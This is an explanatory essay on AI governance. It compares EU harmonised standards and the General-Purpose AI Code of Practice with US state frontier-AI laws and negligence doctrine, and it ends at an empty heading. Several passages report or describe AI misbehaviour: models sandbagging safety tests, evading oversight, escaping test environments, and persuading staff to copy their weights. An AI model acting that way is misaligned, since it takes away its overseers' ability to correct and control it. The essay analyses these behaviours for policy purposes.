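EN 18286 is intended mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A system counts as high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The standard does not govern how Anthropic or OpenAI handles the dangers of its newest model. The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, where the stricter duties depend on how capable the model is. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. None of the ten areas in the Commission's request concerns these models.

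One company can fall under both sets of rules. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on one of its own models, the model would fall under the general-purpose chapter and the tool under the high-risk chapter, where EN 18286 could help with compliance. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both the model and the tool when they come from the same company, except in some sectors.

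For general-purpose models, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes the place of a standard. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a provider to have a safety and security framework, much like the frontier safety frameworks that companies had been publishing on their own.

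A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the Commission cites a harmonised standard. The Commission has also committed to focusing on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes inspections more predictable. When it sets a fine, it must take commitments under the Code into account. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

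Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could legally find that a company followed the Code and still broke the Act, though this would be awkward because the Commission assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025.

| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
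|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission | Independent experts, with companies and others |
| Benefit of following it | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance |
| What other companies must show | That they meet the Act | That their solution is at least equivalent | That they have adequate alternative means |
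| Example under the AI Act | EN 18286 | None known | General-Purpose AI Code |

About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many small European firms. No large Chinese developer was on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

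Mistral signed the Code, but at the end of 2025 it still had not published the framework it had promised in Seoul. The Code requires a signatory with a systemic-risk model to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, though it need not publish the whole document. Nobody enforced the Seoul promise, but a regulator can ask a company in that position to show the framework the Code requires.

### The lost power to make the Code general

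Article 56(6) of the Act originally also allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" within the Union. The effect on companies that had not signed the code was never settled. In the EU's data protection law, the same phrase makes a code usable in every member state without forcing anyone to join. Some companies feared that in the AI Act it could make the Code binding on everyone.

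In July 2026, lawmakers removed the power to approve codes by formal act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

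The Commission could still give the Code's contents more legal force in other ways, though all are slower or narrower. It could ask CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models, which would carry a presumption of conformity and replace the Code. If it made that request and they failed to deliver, it could turn the Code's measures into common specifications. When a provider under scrutiny for a serious systemic risk offers to take particular measures, the Commission can also make that offer binding by a formal decision, even if the provider, like Meta, has not signed the Code.

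### How voluntary is voluntary?

A company that finds a better method than the one in a cited standard can use it without any legal disadvantage. For this reason, the Commission and the standards bodies call the standards voluntary.

The argument against calling the standards voluntary is that proving compliance is harder without them. The AI Act's requirements are so general that a company that doesn't follow the standard has to work out what they mean, build evidence for its reading and accept the risk that an authority disagrees. A company that follows the standard avoids most of this. If the difference in effort and risk is large enough, nearly everyone will follow the standard, and customers will start to ask for it. The few companies that don't follow it will then look suspicious even if their products are good.

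In *Fra.bo v DVGW* (2012), the Court of Justice held that DVGW, a private German association, had to respect the EU's rules on the free movement of goods as a government would, because it in reality controlled access to the German market. DVGW had cancelled the certificate for copper pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company, because Fra.bo had not passed its new test. German law accepted other proof of quality, but almost all German customers bought only certified fittings.

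For high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition, the AI Act lets a provider assess its own compliance if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. A provider may choose not to apply them in full, but it must then pay for an assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. The same requirement applies if no such standards or specifications exist.

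The argument is weaker for most other high-risk systems, whose providers assess themselves either way. It also depends on the standards existing, and they cover only one of ten areas, so companies still have to interpret most of the Act themselves.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and Meta refused. Refusing is easier for a company that can afford lawyers, as Meta can, because the Commission's guidelines say a non-signatory can expect more requests for information and may have to compare its own measures with the Code's. The Code can therefore become the standard for judging even a company that rejected it. For a company that signs, the text begins to work much like law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the Code's commitments as lawyers interpret statutes, by the ordinary meaning of the words,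 the surrounding text and the purpose. That commitment requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work. Companies' own frameworks had assigned such roles in very different ways, so the Code is more precise on this point than the practice it grew out of.

### The *James Elliott* case

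The leading judgment on the legal status of harmonised standards arose from a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. Repairs cost about €1.5 million. The contract required the stone to comply with the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard for construction materials. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard.

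In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard is part of EU law. A private body had written the standard in question, EN 13242, but the Commission had requested it, managed and monitored the process, and given it legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal. The Court accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance in other ways, but found that this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

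The judgment partly supports the argument that these standards are binding. It treats a harmonised standard as law in the sense that the EU's highest court can interpret it, but it does not make compliance compulsory. It also weakens the claim that a standard is only a private technical document, which makes the way committees write standards a matter of public concern. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is part of the debate about that process.

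The Court's other answers in *James Elliott* matter more to anyone harmed by a product. It ruled that the harmonised standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone met the contract. The EU's construction law presumed that a conforming product was fit for use, but this did not require the courts to find the stone of good enough quality under Irish sales law. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, a provider could follow EN 18286, satisfy the regulator, and still lose a claim by a customer whose recruitment tool turned away good applicants. The Act's presumption of conformity helps a company against the authorities that enforce the Act but is not a general defence.

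### What late standards did to the law

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems listed by use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and toys. By the autumn of 2025, none of the requested standards was ready. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

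In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on the slow appointment of national authorities and on the late standards, which had made compliance more of a burden than expected. The law had always allowed companies to comply without the standards, but lawmakers still judged that it could not sensibly start until at least some were available. This is perhaps the best evidence that the standards are not fully voluntary in practice. If following them were just one convenient option among several, their absence would not have been a good reason to postpone the law.

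The Commission originally proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and on fixed dates at the latest. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text replaced this link with fixed delays. Lawmakers chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so companies got the longest delay on offer. However, the start no longer depends on a committee in which many members work for the companies the law will bind. Under the proposal, those companies would have gained time whenever the drafting stalled. Legal 500 advises businesses not to count on another extension, although lawmakers have now shown that they will move the date when standards are late.

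The postponement will still have some effect after the new deadlines pass. A high-risk system on the market before its duties begin is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Under the amended rules, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A hiring tool launched in the autumn of 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from its first day.

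The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, although no harmonised standard exists for them either. The Code was ready three weeks earlier, less than a year after work on it started. It gives companies less legal protection than a standard would, but it meant lawmakers did not have to choose between postponing the rules for frontier models and enforcing them without guidance.

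If most of the other nine areas still have no cited standard in December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to prove compliance directly against the text of the Act, unless the Commission adopts common specifications to fill the gaps.

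## How American law turns company safety documents into duties

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and no American official can give a standard a presumption of conformity. A company's safety documents can still acquire legal force in three ways. A statute can require the company to publish its own safety framework and then follow it. A law can point to a standard written by a private committee and make it compulsory, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. And after an accident, a court can find a company negligent if a judge or jury decides that it took less care than a reasonable company would have.

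### California's SB 53

California built its law on what companies were already doing. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with an equally powerful model need only publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

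"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside the definition.

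A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
2. Setting capability thresholds and testing models against them
3. Applying safeguards on the basis of the results
4. Reviewing the tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
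6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting unreleased model weights
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Internal governance
10. Managing risks from the company's own use of its models

"Describe how it approaches" is weak wording because it lets the company decide what goes in the document. The duty attached to the finished document is much stronger, since the company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it.

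SB 53 names no standard, and a developer could probably satisfy its clause on standards by explaining how it decides which ones to use. But if the developer chooses to promise in its framework that it will follow ISO/IEC 42001, the duty to comply with the framework makes that promise enforceable, though only against that developer.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered, whereas fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The state law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost more than $1 million.

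A developer may also loosen its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold first and publish its justification afterwards.

### New York and Illinois

Lawmakers had earlier tried to limit what companies could release. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Both states kept the provisions that rely on the company's own safety document.

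Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Illinois copied much of it word for word in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
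|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services oversee developers. In Illinois, a large developer must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency from 2027, giving its ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the law.

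The main difference in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the annual audit. An independent auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove the same passages from the copy it sends to the attorney general.

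### Two California laws on auditors

California added two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

California's SB 813 sets up state recognition for "independent verification organizations", auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for recognising these organisations and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire such an organisation, and failing to meet a standard under the law doesn't by itself create liability. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework".

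Earlier drafts appear to have included three measures that the signed law lacks. The January 2026 version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A later committee analysis from the California State Assembly defines an "advanced safety standard" that the state would publish for systems that go well beyond minimum compliance. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an unsigned summary of an early draft, suggests that certification might have protected developers in court.

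AB 1405 regulates the auditors. It requires the same agency to open a public register by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, without registering.

A registered auditor can't review its own work, or assign someone who had material responsibility for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Its report must disclose what it didn't examine and where its access was insufficient. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward, but the final version dropped that restriction.

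California will therefore have a register of auditors but will not require frontier audits. Illinois will require them, starting a year before California's register has to open, but will have no register of its own. California's register will probably not cover the Illinois audits, since AB 1405 asks auditors to list the California laws under which they work.

### When a law points to a private standard

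Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, a federal agency that needs a technical standard must use one from a private voluntary consensus body unless that would be illegal or impractical, and must explain why if it writes its own. The White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to apply this rule in Circular A-119, whose criteria for these bodies are much like ANSI's. A finished INCITS standard for frontier AI would therefore easily qualify, but a company's framework or guidance that the Frontier Model Forum writes for its members would not.

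The preference has had little effect on frontier AI because no federal agency has clear power to set binding safety rules for its developers. Agencies could still write a standard into their purchasing contracts. States can also refer to private standards, but the 1995 act doesn't apply to them.

A reference to a standard can be fixed or open. A fixed reference names one edition. Federal regulations must use fixed references, so a later edition has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. If an agency adopted a 2029 edition of the INCITS standard and the committee tightened its tests in 2030, developers would still have to meet only the 2029 requirements. An old edition can remain in force for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's workplace safety rules still cite some standards from the 1950s and 1960s.

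An open reference adopts whatever edition of a standard is current, so the law changes whenever the standards committee revises its text. That suits a fast-moving technology, but it lets a private body change people's legal duties without a vote by elected officials. If AI companies dominated the committee, they could loosen the law that binds them. Many state courts have struck down open references as an improper delegation of legislative power.

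AB 1405 leaves the choice of standard particularly open. It requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model being audited", to the extent that such standards are available, but names no document or standards body. Until the INCITS project or something like it is complete, an auditor of a frontier model could argue that no appropriate standard exists.

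SB 53 has an unusual variant that applies only to reporting serious incidents. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as its own reporting rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. After that, failing to meet the document violates California law, even if the document is only advisory under federal law. Illinois has a broader version in which the federal document can replace the state's whole act, but only if the document also requires equivalent outside audits.

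### Common practice and reasonable care

A negligence claim does not require a framework, standard or AI statute. The injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The natural defense is that the company did what everyone else in the industry does.

The leading American case on that defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the storm warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. Only one tug company generally supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a receiver was cheap and could have saved the barges. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but said that a whole industry may lag behind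 and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an outside biosecurity review costs $5 million and would cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The review would reduce expected losses by $10 million, so skipping it would be negligent even if no other developer paid for one. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI because nobody can estimate such probabilities well. A court would therefore probably rely more on common practice, though it would not have to treat that practice as decisive.

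Published safety frameworks make it easier to prove what is common practice among AI developers. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had conditions for halting deployment. A person harmed by one of the other three companies could cite that figure as evidence that the company took too little care, and a company with such conditions could cite it in its defence. Courts also generally admit a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness, but they don't treat it as proof, because that would make a company with strict rules easier to sue than one with none.

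SB 53 leaves these claims intact. Its duties are additional to other law, so publishing a framework and following it is not a defence to a negligence suit. The Illinois act does not give injured people a right to sue for violations of it, but it also preserves existing remedies. SB 813 applies the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* to audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

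The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would have reversed this by protecting a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published both documents would therefore not have been liable for critical harms caused by ordinary carelessness.

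Negligence law could cost a developer much more than SB 53, since damages for a billion-dollar accident would far exceed a $1 million penalty. But it applies only after someone has been hurt, and causation would be hard to prove if a criminal had used the model and could have found similar help elsewhere.

### A precise framework and a vague one

Alder and Birch are two imaginary developers, both large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. Alder states in its framework that it will run a named simulated cyberattack ten times before each release. If the model succeeds three or more times, Alder will not release it until an outside tester confirms in writing that the safeguards work. Birch states in its framework that it "assesses cyber risk using appropriate methods and applies proportionate safeguards".

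Both companies train a model that succeeds in four attempts out of ten, add the same filter, and release the model without consulting an outside tester.

Alder and Birch behaved identically, but only Alder has clearly broken the law. The attorney general can prove Alder's breach with the test log, the release date and the missing confirmation. To win against Birch, the state would have to show that the tests were not "appropriate" or the filter not "proportionate". SB 53 defines neither word, and Birch would hire experts to dispute the state's claim.

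Alder's lawyers would probably respond by changing "will not release" to "will consider delaying". They might also move the numbers into an unpublished manual, or let executives approve exceptions. A company can also separate its legal filing from its voluntary policy. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The split makes it harder to argue that the more ambitious promises are legally binding, though there are ordinary reasons to keep a legal filing apart from a policy that changes often. The law's ban on false or misleading statements still covers what a company says, in any document, about managing catastrophic risk.

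Other pressures favour Alder. A precise framework is more useful to customers and outside researchers. If Alder follows its framework, the document is good evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, while Birch's proves almost nothing. A framework too vague to "describe" how the company sets its thresholds would itself be a violation, although it is unclear where a court would draw that line. And with penalties this low, a company that values its reputation for safety might accept the legal risk of being specific.

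Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of vagueness by prescribing minimum content. For each threshold, the law could require a company to name a test, the result that triggers action, the action itself, and the person who may approve an exception. Birch would then have to write something that an outsider could check. But it could still choose a test that hardly any model would fail, or set the trigger at nine successes out of ten. To prevent that, the law would also need a minimum level of strictness, either in the statute itself, where it would soon be out of date, or in a standard that the statute refers to.

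The Illinois audit might make precise promises even riskier. An auditor would quickly discover that Alder had no written confirmation, but at Birch the auditor would find that someone had assessed the risk and added a safeguard, and could fairly conclude that the company had substantially complied. The audit's compulsory review of internal controls offers some protection against this, because an auditor could report that Birch's staff have no clear rule for deciding when to stop a release. Audits would help more if the auditor also had to judge whether the framework is specific enough to test, which Illinois does not expressly require.

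### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law by the autumn of 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

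Some federal politicians have tried harder to remove the state laws than to replace them. Federal law can override (or "pre-empt") state law, but this normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Late that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

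President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and called for a legislative proposal to pre-empt those laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. But a lawsuit could succeed on other grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), for example, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation, because those parts probably compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. Reports on weapons risks and security are more factual, so SB 53 should be easier to defend.

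Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have already created "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is also unlikely to write a different safety framework for each state when the required contents are nearly the same. However, these laws mostly require companies to keep commitments they wrote themselves, and only Illinois will require them to pay someone to check that they do.

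The effect of a federal law would depend on the kind of pre-emption Congress chose. If the law set a minimum, Illinois could keep its audits. If it barred states from regulating frontier developers at all, SB 53 would no longer apply, because its own text yields to federal pre-emption. Unless Congress replaced it with a similar duty, the frameworks would become voluntary again, and negligence law would be the main legal constraint left in the states, if Congress had not pre-empted that too.

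## How new requirements enter a code and old ones leave

California and Illinois make large developers follow safety documents that the developers themselves can rewrite. The power to add or delete an item is therefore nearly as important as the duty to comply. The same is true of codes and standards that many companies share. A new item usually gets in by one of six routes:

| Route | Who can start it | Evidence asked for | Who can block it |
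|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by a drafting member | Anyone in the drafting group | A reason and some wording, rarely a fixed test | The rest of the group, or whoever controls the text |
| Scheduled revision | The body that owns the text, on a date set in advance | Experience with the current version | Voting members, or signatories that refuse the new version |
| "State of the art" clause | Anyone who publishes a better method | That the method works and suits the risk | Nobody in advance, though a company can dispute that it applies |
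| Regulator's request | An authority with the legal power to ask | A legal duty that needs more detail | The body that receives the request, by refusing or delivering late |
| Copying from another code | The drafters of the code that copies | That a respected text already has the item | Whoever approves the code that copies |
| Reaction to an incident | Companies or governments, often under public pressure | An account of what went wrong, often incomplete | The companies that have to agree, if the code is voluntary |

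A member's proposal can take years to pass in a formal standards body, but a company can change its own framework in days because its leaders can approve the change alone.

Drafters often copy from other codes and sometimes acknowledge it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes in footnotes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks. METR's template for developers, the *Safety and Security Framework*, lists the same four main risks as its main source, the third draft of the EU's code of practice. Copying saves drafters from having to justify each requirement again, but it can also spread mistakes.

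### Duties that follow the state of the art

A state-of-the-art clause lets a duty grow without anyone amending the text. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) applied the same idea to safety frameworks. Each framework had to reflect relevant research and use the best known procedures for assessing and reducing risks, taking into account what other companies had published.

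If a developer publishes a reliable way to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, the method can become an expectation without a committee meeting. Once experts accept that it works, other signatories have to use it or explain why their own approach is good enough. The draft required only procedures proportionate to the risk, not the most thorough or most conservative framework, so signatories had some room.

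How demanding such a clause is depends on its wording. In 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three versions:

- **Generally recognised rules of technology** are what most practitioners already accept, so they lag behind the best methods.
- **The state of the art** is the front of technical development, even if most practitioners haven't caught up.
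- **The state of science and technology** includes every precaution that current science considers necessary. If a precaution isn't yet feasible, the authority has to refuse the licence.

Under a "generally recognised rules" clause, a developer could ignore the new sandbagging test until most of its competitors used it. Under a "state of the art" clause, which the AI Act uses, it would have to adopt the test once the method was shown to work. Only a "science and technology" clause would block a release if scientists thought such a test was necessary but nobody had managed to build one.

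This route has two weaknesses. A developer that keeps its best method secret doesn't raise the standard for anyone else. And if several leading developers stopped testing for a risk, another company could claim that the state of the art no longer included that test. The draft's reference to research findings gives some protection, since published research remains available even if companies lose interest in it.

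### Who wrote the European code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a good case for studying the other routes because its drafts are public. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. The experts could not have a financial interest in the outcome. Several, including Yoshua Bengio, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, had already written about AI safety rules, so ideas from their earlier work could easily enter the code.

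Nearly 1,000 organisations and people took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre policy brief by Torchio and Goodger (2025). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, about four weeks over Christmas for the second, and less than three weeks for the third. They sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The European Commission used its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) to ask participants to rate every measure. The chairs also held separate workshops with the companies the Code would cover.

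Participants could propose changes and raise objections, but they had no vote. The chairs decided what to change and sometimes explained why. The first draft required a company's safety report to match the one it used internally when deciding whether to release a model. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then demand strict approval before staff could research a risk. The chairs dropped the rule and instead asked companies to include their reasons for the release decision. The objection, the removal and the replacement are all on record, which is rare.

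Other items left the Code with less explanation. The second draft proposed numerical indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable level. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them and said they should not be expected to return. The loss was probably small, because the indicators mostly measured whether a company had written something down. The second draft also had a separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger list its removal among the most notable late changes, although the final Code still includes a promise not to retaliate against staff who report concerns to the authorities.

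The companies couldn't veto an item, but they could refuse to sign. Torchio and Goodger report that industry repeatedly threatened not to sign, and that US officials also tried to influence the text. They cite experts in the working groups who found the Commission much less open from around the third draft. No draft appeared in the four months before the final text, so the reasons for the last changes are the hardest to reconstruct.

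A review of the Code is due by 2027. Under the third draft, signatories would still have to sign any update, so each company could refuse new commitments, though not its duties under the AI Act.

### Two risks through four texts

Harmful manipulation and loss of control appear in every version of the Code. Both have a basis in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions disinformation and problems of control among the possible systemic risks.

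| Text | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | "Persuasion and manipulation", one of six listed risks | Inability to control powerful autonomous models, one of six, with automated AI research listed separately |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation", one of five risks that signatories must treat as systemic | "Loss of human oversight", one of five, now including automated AI research |
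| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | "Harmful manipulation", one of four compulsory risks | "Loss of control", one of four |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | "Harmful manipulation", one of four specified risks | "Loss of control", one of four |

The first draft defined manipulation very broadly. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge. A company would have struggled to test a model for most of these. In the second draft, the chairs dropped the word "persuasion" from the heading and required harm on a large scale, with election interference as an example. This made it clearer that the item excluded ordinary persuasion, such as a chatbot talking someone into exercising more. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* still cited the manipulation item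 as an example of ambiguity that left too much to the company's judgement. The final version covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so deceiving a single minister could now count.

According to Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*, the code's first draft listed the automated use of AI for research separately from loss of control. The second draft made it an example of lost oversight, together with models that deceive people or evade supervision. The third draft returned to the term "loss of control", and the final text describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

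Large-scale illegal discrimination was one of six compulsory risks in the first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and one of five in the second, but the third draft moved it to a group that companies only had to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that Recital 110 of the AI Act explicitly names discrimination and harm to privacy. Recitals are part of the law's preamble, and a mention there was evidently not enough to keep the risk on the compulsory list.

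CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) both find that the final Code still gives four risks special treatment: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company must assess these four every time. The optional group of risks is gone, and companies must now follow a set process to look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They have to assess discrimination, for example, only if they identify it as a systemic risk through this process. Torchio and Goodger are therefore only partly right that the final Code removed the taxonomy of risks and no longer ranks them.

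The second draft also explained how the chairs had chosen the risks. They considered whether a harm could spread quickly or be irreversible, whether major international documents recognised it, and whether a company could assess it. They also looked for existing work showing that at least some aspects of the risk could be tested. None of these considerations required the harm to have happened already.

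### A clause that followed incidents

In 2026, several leading developers disclosed that models under test had reached computer systems outside their test environments. The White House accord of 29 September then called on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine notes that this wording followed disclosures from three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

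The incidents probably led to the clause, though the order of events does not prove it. The wording closely matches what had happened, and such a short accord had room for very few specific dangers.

But the idea was older than the incidents. The second draft of the EU's code, from December 2024, listed models evading human oversight. In April 2025, OpenAI warned that a model able to get around its isolated test environment or its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. SB 53 includes a model's escape from control among its catastrophic risks. The accord's clause could have come from any of these texts, even if no incident had occurred. Establishing whether the incidents prompted it would require an earlier draft of the accord that lacked the clause, or an account from someone who negotiated it, and neither is known to be public.

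The incidents probably gave an existing concern higher priority and made its wording more specific. But wording that describes the last accident can miss other kinds. For example, a model that persuaded an employee to copy its weights to another company's server might never itself access a system in an unintended way. "Unintended" is also unclear in a cybersecurity test, where the developer wants the model to break into something. Requiring developers to list in advance the systems a model may attack could make the clause testable, because attacking any other system would count as a breach.

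### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

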